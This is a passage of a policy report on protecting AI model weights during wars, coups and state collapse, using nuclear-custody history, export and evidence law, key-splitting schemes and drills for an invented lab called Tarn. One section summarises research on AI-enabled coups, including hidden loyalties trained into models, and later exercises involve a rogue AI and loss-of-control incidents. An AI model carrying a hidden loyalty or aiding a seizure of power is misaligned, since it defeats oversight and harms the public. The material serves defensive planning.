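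A lab without such a contract may be able to rely on an investment treaty, in which two or more states promise to protect each other's investors. Leeds Beckett University (2026) counts 2,660 international investment agreements and considers whether they could compensate Amazon for the Iranian strikes. Many require the host state to provide "full protection and security", which means taking reasonable care, not guaranteeing safety. In 1990, in the first case under such a treaty, arbitrators ordered Sri Lanka to pay $460,000 for a shrimp farm destroyed during an operation by its security forces, because the state had not taken reasonable precautions. Many investments are not covered by a treaty. The United States has one with Bahrain, for example, but had none with the UAE when Amazon opened its data centres there. National security exceptions can also defeat claims for wartime losses.

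These remedies provide money, usually years later. The money may replace a building, but an arbitrator cannot undo a government's copying of a model. Treaty protection like that of Estonia's data embassy would be better because it forbids the host government to enter, but a company needs its home government to negotiate it.

### Legal traps in the plan

Several steps that make sense technically could break the law, often because the lab takes them without permission or too late.

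| Step | What may stand in the way | What to arrange in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Send a copy of the weights abroad | Export controls | A licence or written ruling for each destination |
| Give a foreigner a key share | Controls on releasing technology to foreigners, even at home | Approval for each holder |
| Move accelerators to another country | Controls on re-exporting the chips, and the host's customs rules | Approved destinations |
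| Erase a site | An order to preserve or hand over the data | A lawyer who can stop the erasure at any hour |
| Refuse to unlock a site | A court order, with prison for contempt | Legal advice for every key holder |

American export law on weights is unsettled. A January 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, put controls on model weights, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. A lab that needs no licence today could therefore receive a letter like Anthropic's tomorrow. This is another reason to send copies abroad before a crisis.

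Under the general American rules, sending unclassified technology abroad with strong end-to-end encryption does not count as an export, provided nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. Giving a foreigner the means to decrypt it can count as an export. A lab might therefore need a licence to give a foreigner the key but not to keep an encrypted backup abroad. The June letter departed from long-standing advice, so a lab should get the government's view in writing.

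Erasing weights is the step that carries the most legal risk. Under American law, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a current or expected federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. A separate law punishes people who destroy war material during a war or declared emergency to obstruct national defence. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, so it helps if the lab has a written plan, dated well before the crisis, that allows it to erase the weights at a site only to keep them from an enemy. If the plan listed a visit from the lab's own government as a trigger for erasure, it would be strong evidence of that intent.

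Automatic deletion can make a lawful plan unlawful. Suppose a court orders a lab to preserve its weights at noon, and a timer set a week earlier destroys the last key at midnight. A prosecutor could argue that the lab had twelve hours to stop it. A lab that receives an order to preserve or hand over weights should therefore halt all timers and scheduled deletions, including those at foreign sites, because an order against the company may cover every copy it controls. Locking the machines is much safer than destroying keys, both legally and practically, because the lab can reverse it if a court orders it to. Staff also have to check that the order is genuine, which is harder when rival governments issue conflicting ones.

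The lab's own government might instead order the lab to destroy its site before an enemy arrives. The American army blew up oil companies' storage terminals in Manila on 31 December 1941, as Japanese forces approached. It paid for the companies' fuel and vehicles but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that the companies had no constitutional right to compensation for the terminals. A lab that expects such an order should ask beforehand for a written promise of payment, especially if the site holds the only copy of a model.

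### Should the state take custody in wartime?

A government could take charge of the weights in wartime. It has soldiers and air defence, has better intelligence than a company, and can approve its own export licences. It also has more reason to prevent a capture, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. If one official with clear legal authority decided when to move or erase the weights, staff would not have to guess whether they were committing a crime.

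The main argument against custody is that the government may want the model for purposes its makers consider dangerous, which was the issue in the February dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who objected that Congress had not passed the DPA to help officials "extort American companies". Custody would also put several labs' models under one authority, and whoever captured or corrupted that authority would get them all. Allies might also trust American AI less. After the June order, some European customers reportedly moved to Chinese models with downloadable weights (Balents, *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, 2026).

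The law of war adds another objection to transferring ownership of a lab's weights to the government. Under the Hague Regulations, an occupier may take movable state property that is useful in war without paying for it or returning it, while private property has more protection. A lab that made the transfer could therefore lose its best claim to compensation. If the army then ran the model from the lab's building, the building would become a military objective.

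A government can have physical custody of a model without the power to use it. A law passed in peacetime could let the government guard an encrypted copy after an attack or a declaration of war, for a fixed period that only the legislature could extend. The decryption key could be split into five shares, any three of which would unlock the copy, with one held by the government, two by the company, one by a court and one by an institution abroad. The government could then guard the copy but not decrypt it alone, and the company would need at least one other holder to agree. A government at war could still pressure the other holders or change the law. But it would have to persuade or coerce either the company or both the court and the institution abroad, and any of them could make the attempt public.

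## Coups and collapsing states

Splitting a key between a company, a government and a court works only if the holders know who the government is. During a coup or state collapse, they may not. The people giving orders may hold real offices, the guards may back either side, and staff may have only hours to decide. Nobody has publicly described an AI lab going through this, but armies have had to keep control of nuclear weapons during coups. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects several cases and reports that four of the nine states that had built nuclear weapons went through political crises affecting control of them.

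### The French test of April 1961

In April 1961 France was preparing to test a nuclear device at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara. Algeria was still French territory, but President Charles de Gaulle had begun to speak of its independence. On the night of 21 April, four generals who wanted to keep Algeria French launched a revolt in Algiers. *The Algiers Putsch* (Vaïsse, 2021) quotes their broadcast claim that the army controlled both Algeria and the Sahara.

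The test had just slipped to 1 May because the device needed more work. De Gaulle heard about the revolt on 22 April and brought the test forward. According to Tertrais's reconstruction, the rebel leader Maurice Challe then telephoned General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test. Challe asked him not to explode the bomb and to "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry knew Challe well and avoided committing himself. The French commander for the Sahara joined the rebels, and his headquarters ordered every unit in the region to obey Challe.

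Officers at the base did not trust all their own troops, some of whom openly sympathised with the revolt. The base commander kept the armoured units out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. A heavily guarded convoy set off empty for the test tower, while an engineer drove the device's core there in his own Citroën 2CV. At 3 a.m. on 25 April the base cut its links with Algiers. It detonated the device at 6:05, when nobody there knew that the generals had given up about four hours earlier.

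Historians disagree about why France hurried. Donald Brennan wrote in 1968 that France wanted to stop the rebels capturing the device. After talking to French officials, the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins dismissed the story in 2008 as something that never happened. He later wrote a book about it, and RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) treats a rebel capture as conceivable. Tertrais thinks that people at the base did fear a capture, but that de Gaulle mainly wanted to show who was in charge, since he could have had the device destroyed at once.

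They also disagree about Thiry. He may have waited a day to see which side would win, or because the weather forecast was bad. Gregory Giles, another contributor to Sokolski and Tertrais's book, doubts that the device was ready a day earlier. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan point out in the same book that one general's choice decided whether the rebels would get the device.

Even if the rebels had obtained the device, they could not easily have used it as a weapon, because the machinery for assembling it was in the test tower, about 50 kilometres from the stores. AI weights have much less of this protection, because anyone who captures them can run them almost anywhere with the right chips and software.

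### Soviet launch authority in August 1991

On 18 August 1991, plotters cut off the telephones of the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, while he was on holiday in Crimea. The plotters included his vice-president, prime minister, defence minister and the head of the KGB. Gorbachev, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each had a Cheget, a portable console for authorising a nuclear launch.

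The Soviet designers had planned for an enemy attack that killed the president. According to Nikolai Sokov's chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, if the president's console was out of contact for long enough, the other two consoles gained its powers. The plotters could therefore take his authority by cutting his telephone lines. Officers flew his console to Moscow the next day, and he regained control on 21 August, about 73 hours after losing it.

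On the morning of 19 August the plotters put nuclear forces on higher alert for several hours. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the far east of the country, recalled that specialists loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft and gave the crews envelopes with arming codes and targets.

It remains unclear whether the plotters could have started a nuclear war. Sokov thinks they could have ordered retaliation if the warning system had reported an attack, but is unsure whether they could have launched without such a report. Pauly and Sagan consider it plausible that they could have. Tertrais writes that the heads of the three strategic services cut the plotters off from the command system, while Sokov describes an alert order that bypassed those commanders. Both accounts could be true if the commanders acted after the first morning. The situation was no clearer to outsiders at the time.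 The Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted experts who thought the launch system had been at risk, and a day later corrected its statement that the chief of the General Staff supported the coup.

A lab could make the same mistake with its own order of succession. If a deputy gains the chief executive's full powers whenever the chief executive is out of contact, someone who wants those powers only has to cut off the chief executive's communications. A loss of contact should give the deputy power to lock the models, but not to unlock or copy them.

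Sokov notes that the 1991 plot to cut off Gorbachev's nuclear command console needed only three people, because the KGB ran both his bodyguards and his communications. The authorities later split these jobs between separate agencies. A lab should likewise put different people in charge of the chief executive's security and the company's emergency communications.

### Incirlik in July 2016

The United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs at Incirlik, a Turkish air base, according to unofficial reports cited in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016). On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The government closed the airspace and cut the base's power because, it said, some plotters had flown aircraft from Incirlik (*Turkey coup attempt raises fears over safety of US nuclear stockpile*, The Guardian, 2016).

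WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017) reports that the authorities sealed off the base for several hours and arrested its Turkish commander and 11 other service members. The base ran on generators for nearly a week. The Los Angeles Times (2016) reports that the 3,000 American personnel had orders to stay inside the gates.

Harvard's Belfer Center lists several layers of protection for the bombs. They were stored in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, and American troops were responsible for guarding them. The base had added double fences, cameras and intrusion detectors in 2015. The bombs reportedly also had permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code.

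Experts disagreed about whether this was enough. An article reposted by the Stimson Center, an American think tank that had questioned keeping the bombs there, reports that the Congressional Research Service judged them safe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent* later called for the United States to remove the bombs and dismissed rumours that it had already done so. None of these accounts describes an attempt to seize the bombs, so the coup did not test the vaults or the locks.

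The most useful protection at Incirlik was probably that the guards answered to Washington, so a dispute over who ruled Turkey did not divide them. A lab's foreign site usually has local guards, who may have relatives on both sides of a coup. Incirlik also shows that a lawful government may cut off a site because it suspects somebody inside. A lab should therefore have enough generator fuel to shut down properly, and should not assume that a power cut means the plotters are winning.

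### Warheads after the Soviet collapse

*Warheads and Soviet Chaos* (Kramer, 1991) reports that Western governments also worried in 1991 that ethnic conflict in the outlying republics might allow someone to seize warheads there. This may already have come close to happening in Azerbaijan. An anonymous participant told Sokov that in January 1990 a crowd blocked a runway near Baku to stop bombers leaving with nuclear weapons on board. The crew heard that armed men were on their way, fired a cannon into the concrete to scatter the crowd, and took off.

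Moscow then withdrew its tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, from most of the republics. By spring 1991 they probably remained only in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. That autumn, two leading Soviet scientists urged Gorbachev to bring the remaining weapons back to Russia, but foreign ministry experts doubted that the other republics would allow it. A year earlier, the government had been able to move warheads in secret. A lab that waits until a state is visibly breaking up may also need the consent of several governments to move anything.

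The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 with thousands of warheads still outside Russia. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, stopped the withdrawal of tactical weapons in February 1992. It resumed under an agreement that let both sides check each warhead, and it finished in May. Kazakhstan tried to keep its long-range missiles by making their sites a Russian base, and Belarus asked for compensation. The last long-range warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

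Meanwhile, officers had to decide which country they served. In February 1992 about half the officers of a bomber division at Uzin, in Ukraine, swore allegiance to Ukraine, and their commander refused an order to move the aircraft to Russia. By the end of April, all the missile and bomber units in Ukraine had sworn allegiance to it. In May, the crews guarding warheads at two air bases began to change sides too.

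By 1993 Ukraine had the missiles, the bombers and physical control of some warheads, but Moscow still had the codes needed to arm them. Giles notes that the code locks were the only part of the command system that individual units did not control. Moscow had also ordered the removal of targeting data from the cruise missiles before their guards changed sides. Russian missile experts thought Ukraine could gain operational control in nine months, so the codes may only have provided time to negotiate.

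Legal authority was much less clear. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had Gorbachev's console and was supposed to consult the leaders of the other three states before using it, but they could not stop him. The commander of the joint forces reported to all the heads of state at once, so in practice, Sokov says, he was accountable to none of them.

The United States paid for much of the clean-up. In 1991 Congress authorised up to $400 million from the defence budget, under a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send its remaining warheads to Russia in return for security assurances, at least $175 million in American aid and fuel for its nuclear power plants. Project Sapphire and the grants to weapons scientists were part of the same effort.

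Record-keeping suffered in the rush. In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a former Russian security chief, claimed that dozens of portable nuclear devices were missing. The head of a commission Lebed had set up said in 2004 that it had matched the records to the weapons. Sokov also found no credible evidence that any had disappeared. A lab could not settle a similar claim about copied weights by counting.

### What a private lab lacks

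| What protected the weapons | Example | What a lab has |
|---|---|---|
| Technical locks | Moscow kept the arming codes while Ukraine had the warheads | Encryption and split keys, which do not protect a running model |
| Separate custody | A Soviet directorate guarded warheads apart from the units that would fire them | It can keep key holders separate from the engineers who run the models |
| Loyal armed units | American troops guarded the vaults at Incirlik | Hired guards, who cannot hold off an army |
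| Outside money | The United States paid for removals and rewarded Ukraine | Its own reserves, if it can still reach the bank |
| Outside pressure | Washington insisted that the new states give up nuclear weapons | No comparable treaty on captured models |

Encryption can protect a lab's weights better than locks protect nuclear weapons. Pauly and Sagan warn that even the best permissive action link, the lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, only delays someone who has the weapon, because they can eventually bypass the lock or use the material inside. Encrypted weights stay useless to a captor who doesn't have the key. But if the captor gets one unencrypted copy, encrypting the others no longer protects the model, whereas a state that loses one warhead still controls the rest.

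A lab's biggest gap is loyal armed protection. It cannot raise troops, but it can make its guards and operators less dependent on whoever controls the local banks. Peter Feaver, in his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais, describes how military professionalism suffered when Moscow was nominally in charge but Ukraine was better able to provide pay and benefits. Holding a few months' wages abroad would cost a lab little and give staff one less reason to work for the first faction that offers cash.

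### Could control of AI make a coup possible?

Coup plotters have usually needed many people to cooperate. In 1961, conscripts in Algeria heard de Gaulle's appeal on transistor radios, and many refused to follow the rebel officers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need by replacing the soldiers and officials whose refusal might stop a coup. The plotter could be a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company.

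One concern is AI systems built to obey a single leader. Another is that someone could train a hidden loyalty into a system, which might then pass it on to the later systems it helps build. A third is that a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

They want developers to adopt rules that forbid their models to help with a coup, and to let independent experts search the models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. Developers should also protect models from tampering, disclose what their systems can do and how they use their computing power, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest capabilities. Governments should require these measures, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and avoid concentrating all advanced development in one national project unless that is needed to reduce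 other risks.

The most dramatic version of this forecast depends on AI controlling a large share of a country's military force. Sole access is also hard to keep while freely downloadable models are only months behind. But a lab could become a target well before the forecast comes true. Plotters who believe a model will help them track opponents or run ministries whose staff have walked out have a reason to seize it, as earlier plotters seized radio stations.

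A model's refusal to help would protect the public only while the lab controlled the weights, because anyone who seized them could retrain the model. Sharing the strongest capabilities also requires care, because each extra copy of the weights is another that could be stolen. The lab can avoid this by giving a parliament or court access over a network instead of a copy.

### Whose orders should a lab follow?

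A lab could obey whoever holds the capital city, lock its models until a court or another named body confirms who is in charge, or move control abroad beforehand. The table applies each policy to a hypothetical lab in three of the nuclear cases.

| Policy | Algeria, 1961 | Moscow, 1991 | Ukraine, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey whoever holds the capital | The lab follows Paris, correctly | The lab serves the plotters until the coup fails | Moscow and Kyiv both give orders |
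| Lock until a named body confirms | The models are offline for about four days | The models are offline for about three days | The lock could last for years |
| Move control abroad beforehand | The rebels find a locked site | The plotters find a locked site | The new state demands a say |

Obeying whoever holds the capital is simple and probably puts staff in the least danger. It also matches how governments often treat a new regime once it is firmly in control. But it rewards anyone who can occupy a few buildings for a few days with control of the model. Feaver floated a similar idea for nuclear weapons, in which any claimant to power would have to keep them in safe custody to be recognised. He admitted that this would have required the United States to recognise the 1991 coup plotters.

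Official titles would not have helped much either. The Soviet plotters held most of the country's highest offices. De Gaulle, the lawful president, responded to the 1961 revolt by taking emergency powers under the constitution, which could have looked like a coup to someone listening to a radio in the desert.

Locking the models is the best first response because the lab can undo it. The revolt in Algeria lasted about four days, the Soviet coup about three and the Turkish attempt roughly one night, so a seven-day lock would have outlasted them all. But all three failed, and plotters who succeed may control the courts within a week and get any confirmation they want.

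Requiring confirmation from more than one body helps somewhat. Suppose the plotters have a 20% chance of coercing any given body. If the lab needs approval from two out of three, such as the highest court, the leaders of parliament and an independent regulator, the chance that the plotters can force two is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, but all three bodies may be within a short drive of the same barracks. At least one of the bodies should have members or a deputy based elsewhere with the power to act.

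Locking the model can also harm hospitals that rely on it and a lawful government that needs it to resist the coup. The lab can reduce this harm by locking only the sites that soldiers could reach and serving existing customers from its other sites on the usual terms. Neither side should get new access, fewer safeguards or a copy of the weights.

A collapsed state may have no court left to confirm anything, so the lock needs a review date, perhaps after 90 days, when the decision passes to someone outside the country. For a foreign site, this could be the company's headquarters, acting under its home state's laws. A lab whose home state has collapsed would need to have named a foreign institution in advance.

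Moving control abroad works well for a foreign site, where the lab can keep the keys at headquarters from the first day. This resembles the arrangement at Incirlik, except that the lab has no troops at the site. Moving control abroad is much harder to justify in the lab's own country, because it would give foreign keyholders power over an important national asset. Moving the keys during a coup could also break export law, and the winning side might treat it as theft.

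A lab could sensibly combine these policies by keeping control of its foreign sites outside the host countries, locking any threatened site at once, and waiting for confirmation before giving anyone new powers. For models in its home country, splitting the key among the government, the lab, a court and a foreign institution would prevent any one of them from unlocking a stored copy alone.

Staff also need a simple rule for judging orders. They can accept an order to lock a model from almost any official with a plausible claim to authority, since the worst result is an outage. An order to unlock, copy, retrain or erase a model should be in writing and state its legal basis, and staff should verify it by calling a number already on file. This rule is one way to handle the always/never dilemma. Guards and operators should never physically resist soldiers.

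The check should cover whether the order was meant for that site. In early 1992, a cabled order to swear loyalty to Russia reached units in Ukraine, supposedly by mistake. Sokov suggests that Kravchuk may have decided to take command of the strategic forces in Ukraine in response.

### Should a company judge governments?

An AI company that decides which government is legitimate has a power that no voter or parliament gave it. It could call a lawful state of emergency a coup because it dislikes the president, or lock out a new government that threatens to regulate it. The more a country depends on the company's models, the more cutting off its lawful government would resemble a coup. Davidson and his colleagues include company leaders among the possible plotters, so a plan that trusts the chief executive's judgement could make a coup by those leaders easier.

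One reply is that the company cannot avoid choosing. If two groups demand the weights, obeying either one takes a side, even if the company just obeys whichever has more tanks near the building. Another is that refusing to hand over a model gives the company less power than using it would. This is reasonable for an unreleased model in storage, but much weaker if the tax office and the army stop working when the company locks its machines.

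The best answer is to take the judgement away from the company. A legislature could pass a law in peacetime that names the bodies whose confirmation counts, limits how long a lock may last and punishes managers who use one as a bargaining tool. The lock should also prevent the chief executive from running the model for private purposes. Until such a law exists, a company can publish its rule and ask courts and opposition parties to comment on it. The company would still have chosen the rule itself, but people could object before a crisis and see during one whether the company was following it.

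## A worked plan and how to test it

Tarn is an invented company, and its costs are also invented, apart from a few carried over from earlier examples. It trains its models in its home country and rents a 100-megawatt data centre in a host state with a hostile neighbour. The site serves one released two-terabyte model to paying customers and has 300 staff. It earns nearly $200 million a month, so a day offline costs about $6.5 million.

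### The first draft

Nobody will know that fighting is exactly 90 days away, so each point in Tarn's timetable also has a trigger.

| Point and trigger | Action | Who orders it | Cost | How to undo it | What shows it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing of the lease | Store encrypted copies in two other countries, with split keys. Keep the site's key at headquarters and lend the site a copy that expires after 24 hours unless renewed. Get export approvals, visas and a contractual right to shut down | Chief executive | $12 million, then $3 million a year | Recall the drives and end the contracts | A team abroad restores the model from a backup |
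| 90 days: home government advises its citizens to leave | Send no new models. Offer to move families. Book buses and housing | Security chief | $2 million | Families return; deployments resume within hours | Every household has replied and has papers for two routes |
| Seven days: embassies evacuate | Move out all staff except 12 volunteers. Run the site at half load | Site manager | $20 million | Recall staff over days or weeks | The roll call at the destination matches the list |
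| 24 hours: fighting within a day's drive | Lock the site. All but four volunteers leave | Any two of five named people | $6.5 million a day | Restart over several days | Power use drops to almost nothing and a test request for the key fails |
| One hour: enemy troops approach | Destroy every copy of the site's key, order the drives to erase themselves, and leave | Chief executive or named successor | $50 million | Reload the model from a backup | The key modules report a finished wipe and the crew calls from the road |
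| Loss of contact: 30 minutes without word from headquarters | Two people enter the machine hall and shut it down by hand. Six hours later they wipe the site's copy of the key and erase the drives | Senior person on site | Up to $50 million | Reload the model from a backup | Nothing, until contact returns |

The biggest cost before the final day is lost business, because the site runs at half load for most of a week. If the crisis then passes, Tarn has spent about $22 million on a false alarm. If capture would cost $20 billion, the earlier threshold calculation shows that this is worth paying when the chance of capture is above roughly 0.1%.

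### Three trial runs

In the first run, two drones hit the chillers at 3 a.m., and the machines shut down within minutes. Tarn had no warning, so it has taken only the steps in the first row, which are enough to save the model. But the strike also cuts the cable to headquarters, so after half an hour the night shift sends two people into a damaged hall to switch off machines that have already stopped. Another drone could kill them. Six hours later the crew erases a site that nobody is trying to capture. The draft also has no shelter for staff, because its first measures to move people start 90 days before a war.

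The second run tests the plan against an advancing army, the case Tarn wrote the timetable for. The warnings come in the right order but too close together. Embassies leave four days before the invasion instead of seven. The army drafts the bus drivers, as happened to Plus500 in Ukraine, and 130 employees are still in the city on the first morning. The invaders cut communications while they are 60 kilometres away. Two of five authorised people must order a lock, and the crew can reach only one, so it follows the timetable's last row and shuts down by hand. At 15 kilometres an hour, the troops arrive after four hours, before the crew has wiped anything. The site's copy of the key may be valid for another 20 hours, and the soldiers can force the crew to restart the machines.

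In the third run, rebel soldiers seize the telephone exchange at 1 a.m. Twenty minutes later, a colonel arrives at the gate with an order signed by the defence minister. The machines are running with readable weights in memory, and the night shift has no authority to lock them. If the colonel takes control of the hall, he can use the model for up to a day, which is longer than the 2016 Turkish coup attempt lasted. If he leaves the crew alone, they erase the drives at 7:30. By then the lawful government may have retaken the building and ordered Tarn to preserve everything, so erasing them could be a crime.

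So the instructions for a loss of contact fail in all three runs. They endanger the crew after a drone strike, take too long when an army is coming, and could put staff in prison after a coup.

### What Tarn has to change

Tarn's main mistake was to make the same people lock the site and erase it. In the revised plan, anyone on shift can lock the site at once with a button at the guards' desk or in the new shelter. This stops the machines, clears their memory and wipes the site's copy of the key. Only headquarters can unlock the site. If contact is lost, nobody at the site erases anything. Headquarters destroys the original key after its lawyers and the home government agree that an enemy holds the building. Headquarters can take a week to decide, because the drives are unreadable in the meantime.

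The machines should also lock themselves after 15 minutes without contact, instead of when a 24-hour key expires. This will cause false alarms. If the cable fails for that long six times a year and each lock costs half a day's revenue, about $3.3 million, the yearly cost is about $20 million. If Tarn adds a satellite link that is unavailable 5% of the time, and the failures are independent, both links will be down together about 0.3 times a year, at a yearly cost of about $1 million. A storm or a jammer could affect both links, so the real figure would be somewhat higher.

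Tarn adds a staff meeting point away from the building and forbids anyone from going back into a damaged hall for equipment. It hires buses from a company across the border and offers to move all staff and their families at the first trigger. It could also reserve computing power elsewhere for its customers, but that might cost more than the rest of the plan, and Tarn may prefer to give refunds.

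One gap remains. Soldiers who enter the hall before anyone presses the button and leave the links connected get a running model. Tarn can reduce this risk with better doors, but its main protection is its decision, when signing the lease, to send only a model whose capture it could tolerate.

Three runs are also too few. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) advises governments to choose varied scenarios instead of preparing for the most likely one. Britain, for example, ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, and its preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. The paper uses three yes-or-no questions, with a scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers. Tarn could ask whether there is warning, whether the attacker wants the site intact, and whether the attacker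 has a plausible legal claim to it. Its three runs cover three of the eight combinations and miss the others, including a commando raid and a lawful nationalisation after months of talks.

In a pilot of the method, the team rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, and it treats the resulting numbers as illustrations. Some scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI needed up to 12 of those 13, so a single gap could ruin the response. Tarn's first draft had the same weakness, because cutting the site's communications alone would have stopped an order to lock from reaching the crew.

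### Testing the equipment

NIST's contingency-planning guide for American federal computer systems distinguishes tests, which measure whether equipment works, from exercises, in which people practise their roles in a simulated emergency. For the most critical systems, it recommends a full-scale exercise that moves the system to another site and restores it there. Each test should have a pass mark set in advance and lead to a written report and corrections to the plan. The guide deals with disruptions such as fires and power failures, so Tarn has to add a captor to the scenarios it tests.

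Tarn should have a team that did not make the backup restore the model from it alone, using different machines in another country. The team may not copy a missing file from headquarters or call a colleague at the threatened site. Tarn gives them 72 hours. The restored model must match the original on 1,000 stored questions, and its filters must block a set of dangerous requests. Three key holders must combine their shares, which briefly puts the whole key on one machine. Tarn should therefore re-encrypt the copy and issue new shares afterwards.

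NIST also warns that several customers may have contracts for the same standby site, which may not have room for them all after a large disaster. Tarn should ask its provider how many others have reserved the same machines, and run one test restore on a date the provider did not choose.

**Timing a key withdrawal.** Tarn should measure the time from the order until the last machine has cleared its memory and failed to get a key. An average would hide one rack that failed to lock, and a single rack of 72 accelerators can hold several copies of a two-terabyte model. If 699 of Tarn's 700 racks lock within two minutes and one restarts itself, the test has failed. Tarn can practise each month on a tenth of the racks at a quiet hour, but it has to lock the whole site at least once a year because some faults appear only when every machine contacts the key server at once.

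**Searching for unlisted copies.** Software can compare every stored file with digital fingerprints of the weights. It will miss compressed, fine-tuned or encrypted versions, whose contents differ, so the searchers should also ask the owner of every very large file what it is. Two teams working separately can estimate how much they both missed, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 12 unlisted copies, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The estimated total is

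12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together the two teams found 14 copies, so about one is probably still missing. If both teams use the same software, they will tend to overlook the same copies, and the estimate will be too low. The second team should therefore start from purchase records and interviews.

### Cutting the communications

For this drill, Tarn moves customers to other sites and warns the fire brigade, then disconnects the site for six hours without telling the shift. Once the site is disconnected, a referee takes the site manager out of the drill to simulate capture. NIST says every team leader should have a deputy, and staff should be trained well enough to do their jobs without the written plan, because they may not be able to get to it in the first hours.

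The referee records whether the machines lock after 15 minutes, who takes charge, and whether anyone tries to erase a drive. When the links return, the first caller is an actor who imitates the chief executive and demands that staff unlock the machines. Staff pass if they hang up and call the number on file. Tarn must tell everyone in advance that it runs such drills, and nobody should point a weapon or pretend to hurt people. If a real emergency starts, an agreed code word ends the exercise.

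### A tabletop exercise with government

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an emergency around a table without touching equipment. Borchers (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, notes that this takes much less effort than a technical simulation and suits people in less technical jobs. Governments and think tanks have held many such exercises on AI emergencies, and several of the problems they found would affect Tarn.

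Officials can lose time deciding whether they have a crisis. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the participants debated what they were facing instead of responding. They also depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) likewise found no clear thresholds for an emergency response, and advised developers to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

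The right response can also depend on who is attacking. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four American exercises in which participants faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. They wanted opposite policies towards China depending on whether China or a rogue AI was responsible, so they looked for "no-regret" steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Locking Tarn's site is such a step, because it works against an army, a faction or a thief. The participants also wanted secure communications, backup systems and a detailed plan before the crisis, and doubted that the government could organise selective shutdowns with companies at short notice.

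Officials may also be unable to check what a company tells them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six exercises in which an American AI company asked for government support after claiming a breakthrough. Participants had to judge the claim and wanted an agreed framework for working with such companies. If Tarn calls a ministry at 2 a.m. to say that a captured model is dangerous, the ministry will have the same difficulty checking the claim.

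*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a simulated incident at a frontier lab with signs of foreign interference. Peter Huang, a participant, said afterwards there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all.

None of these exercises was about soldiers taking a data centre, though RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions hundreds of simulations, so an unpublished one may have covered it. AI companies are rehearsing too, but apparently not for a military seizure. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that they are preparing for the aftermath of a disaster. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026) says they expect the public and politicians to turn on them, most likely after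 a cyberattack that disables services such as banking.

Tarn can borrow the exercise format used by Smith and colleagues, which takes two hours, involves ten to sixteen people and requires no preparation from them. In the first half, embassies evacuate. In the second, the colonel arrives while the host state's ambassador telephones headquarters to demand the key. Before leaving the exercise, officials from the home government have to say who would tell Tarn which faction they recognise, whether they could approve an export licence at night, and whether they would object to erasing the site.

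Meeting has some value in itself. The first American government exercise on AI incidents with industry, in 2024, helped each side learn whom to contact on the other, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). But josephtlucas, in *Thoughts*, a blog post about that exercise, objects that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve, and recommends asking what each side lacks. Tarn and the ministry could each bring a list of what they lack. The host government should have a separate session limited to drone strikes, fire and power cuts, since its officials may one day try to take the weights and shouldn't learn how they are protected.

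All this testing would cost roughly $2 million a year, which the site earns in less than eight hours. Most of the cost comes from taking the site offline for six hours during the communications drill.

### How an outsider could judge the plan

An insurer, regulator or large customer can ask for test results, but cannot expect to see the evacuation routes or the names of key holders. An independent auditor can confirm the results without publishing the plan. The limits below are suggestions, since no published standard seems to set them.

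| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| When did a new team last restore the model from the backup alone? | Within six months, in under 72 hours | Staff check the files but have never run the model |
| How long did the slowest machine take to lock? | Under five minutes, in an unannounced drill | The company gives only an average |
| How many unlisted copies did the last search find? | A few, with an estimate of how many remain | None, and only one team looked |
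| Which steps fail if one person is missing? | None, in a drill where the auditor chose who was missing | Any step that needs one named person |
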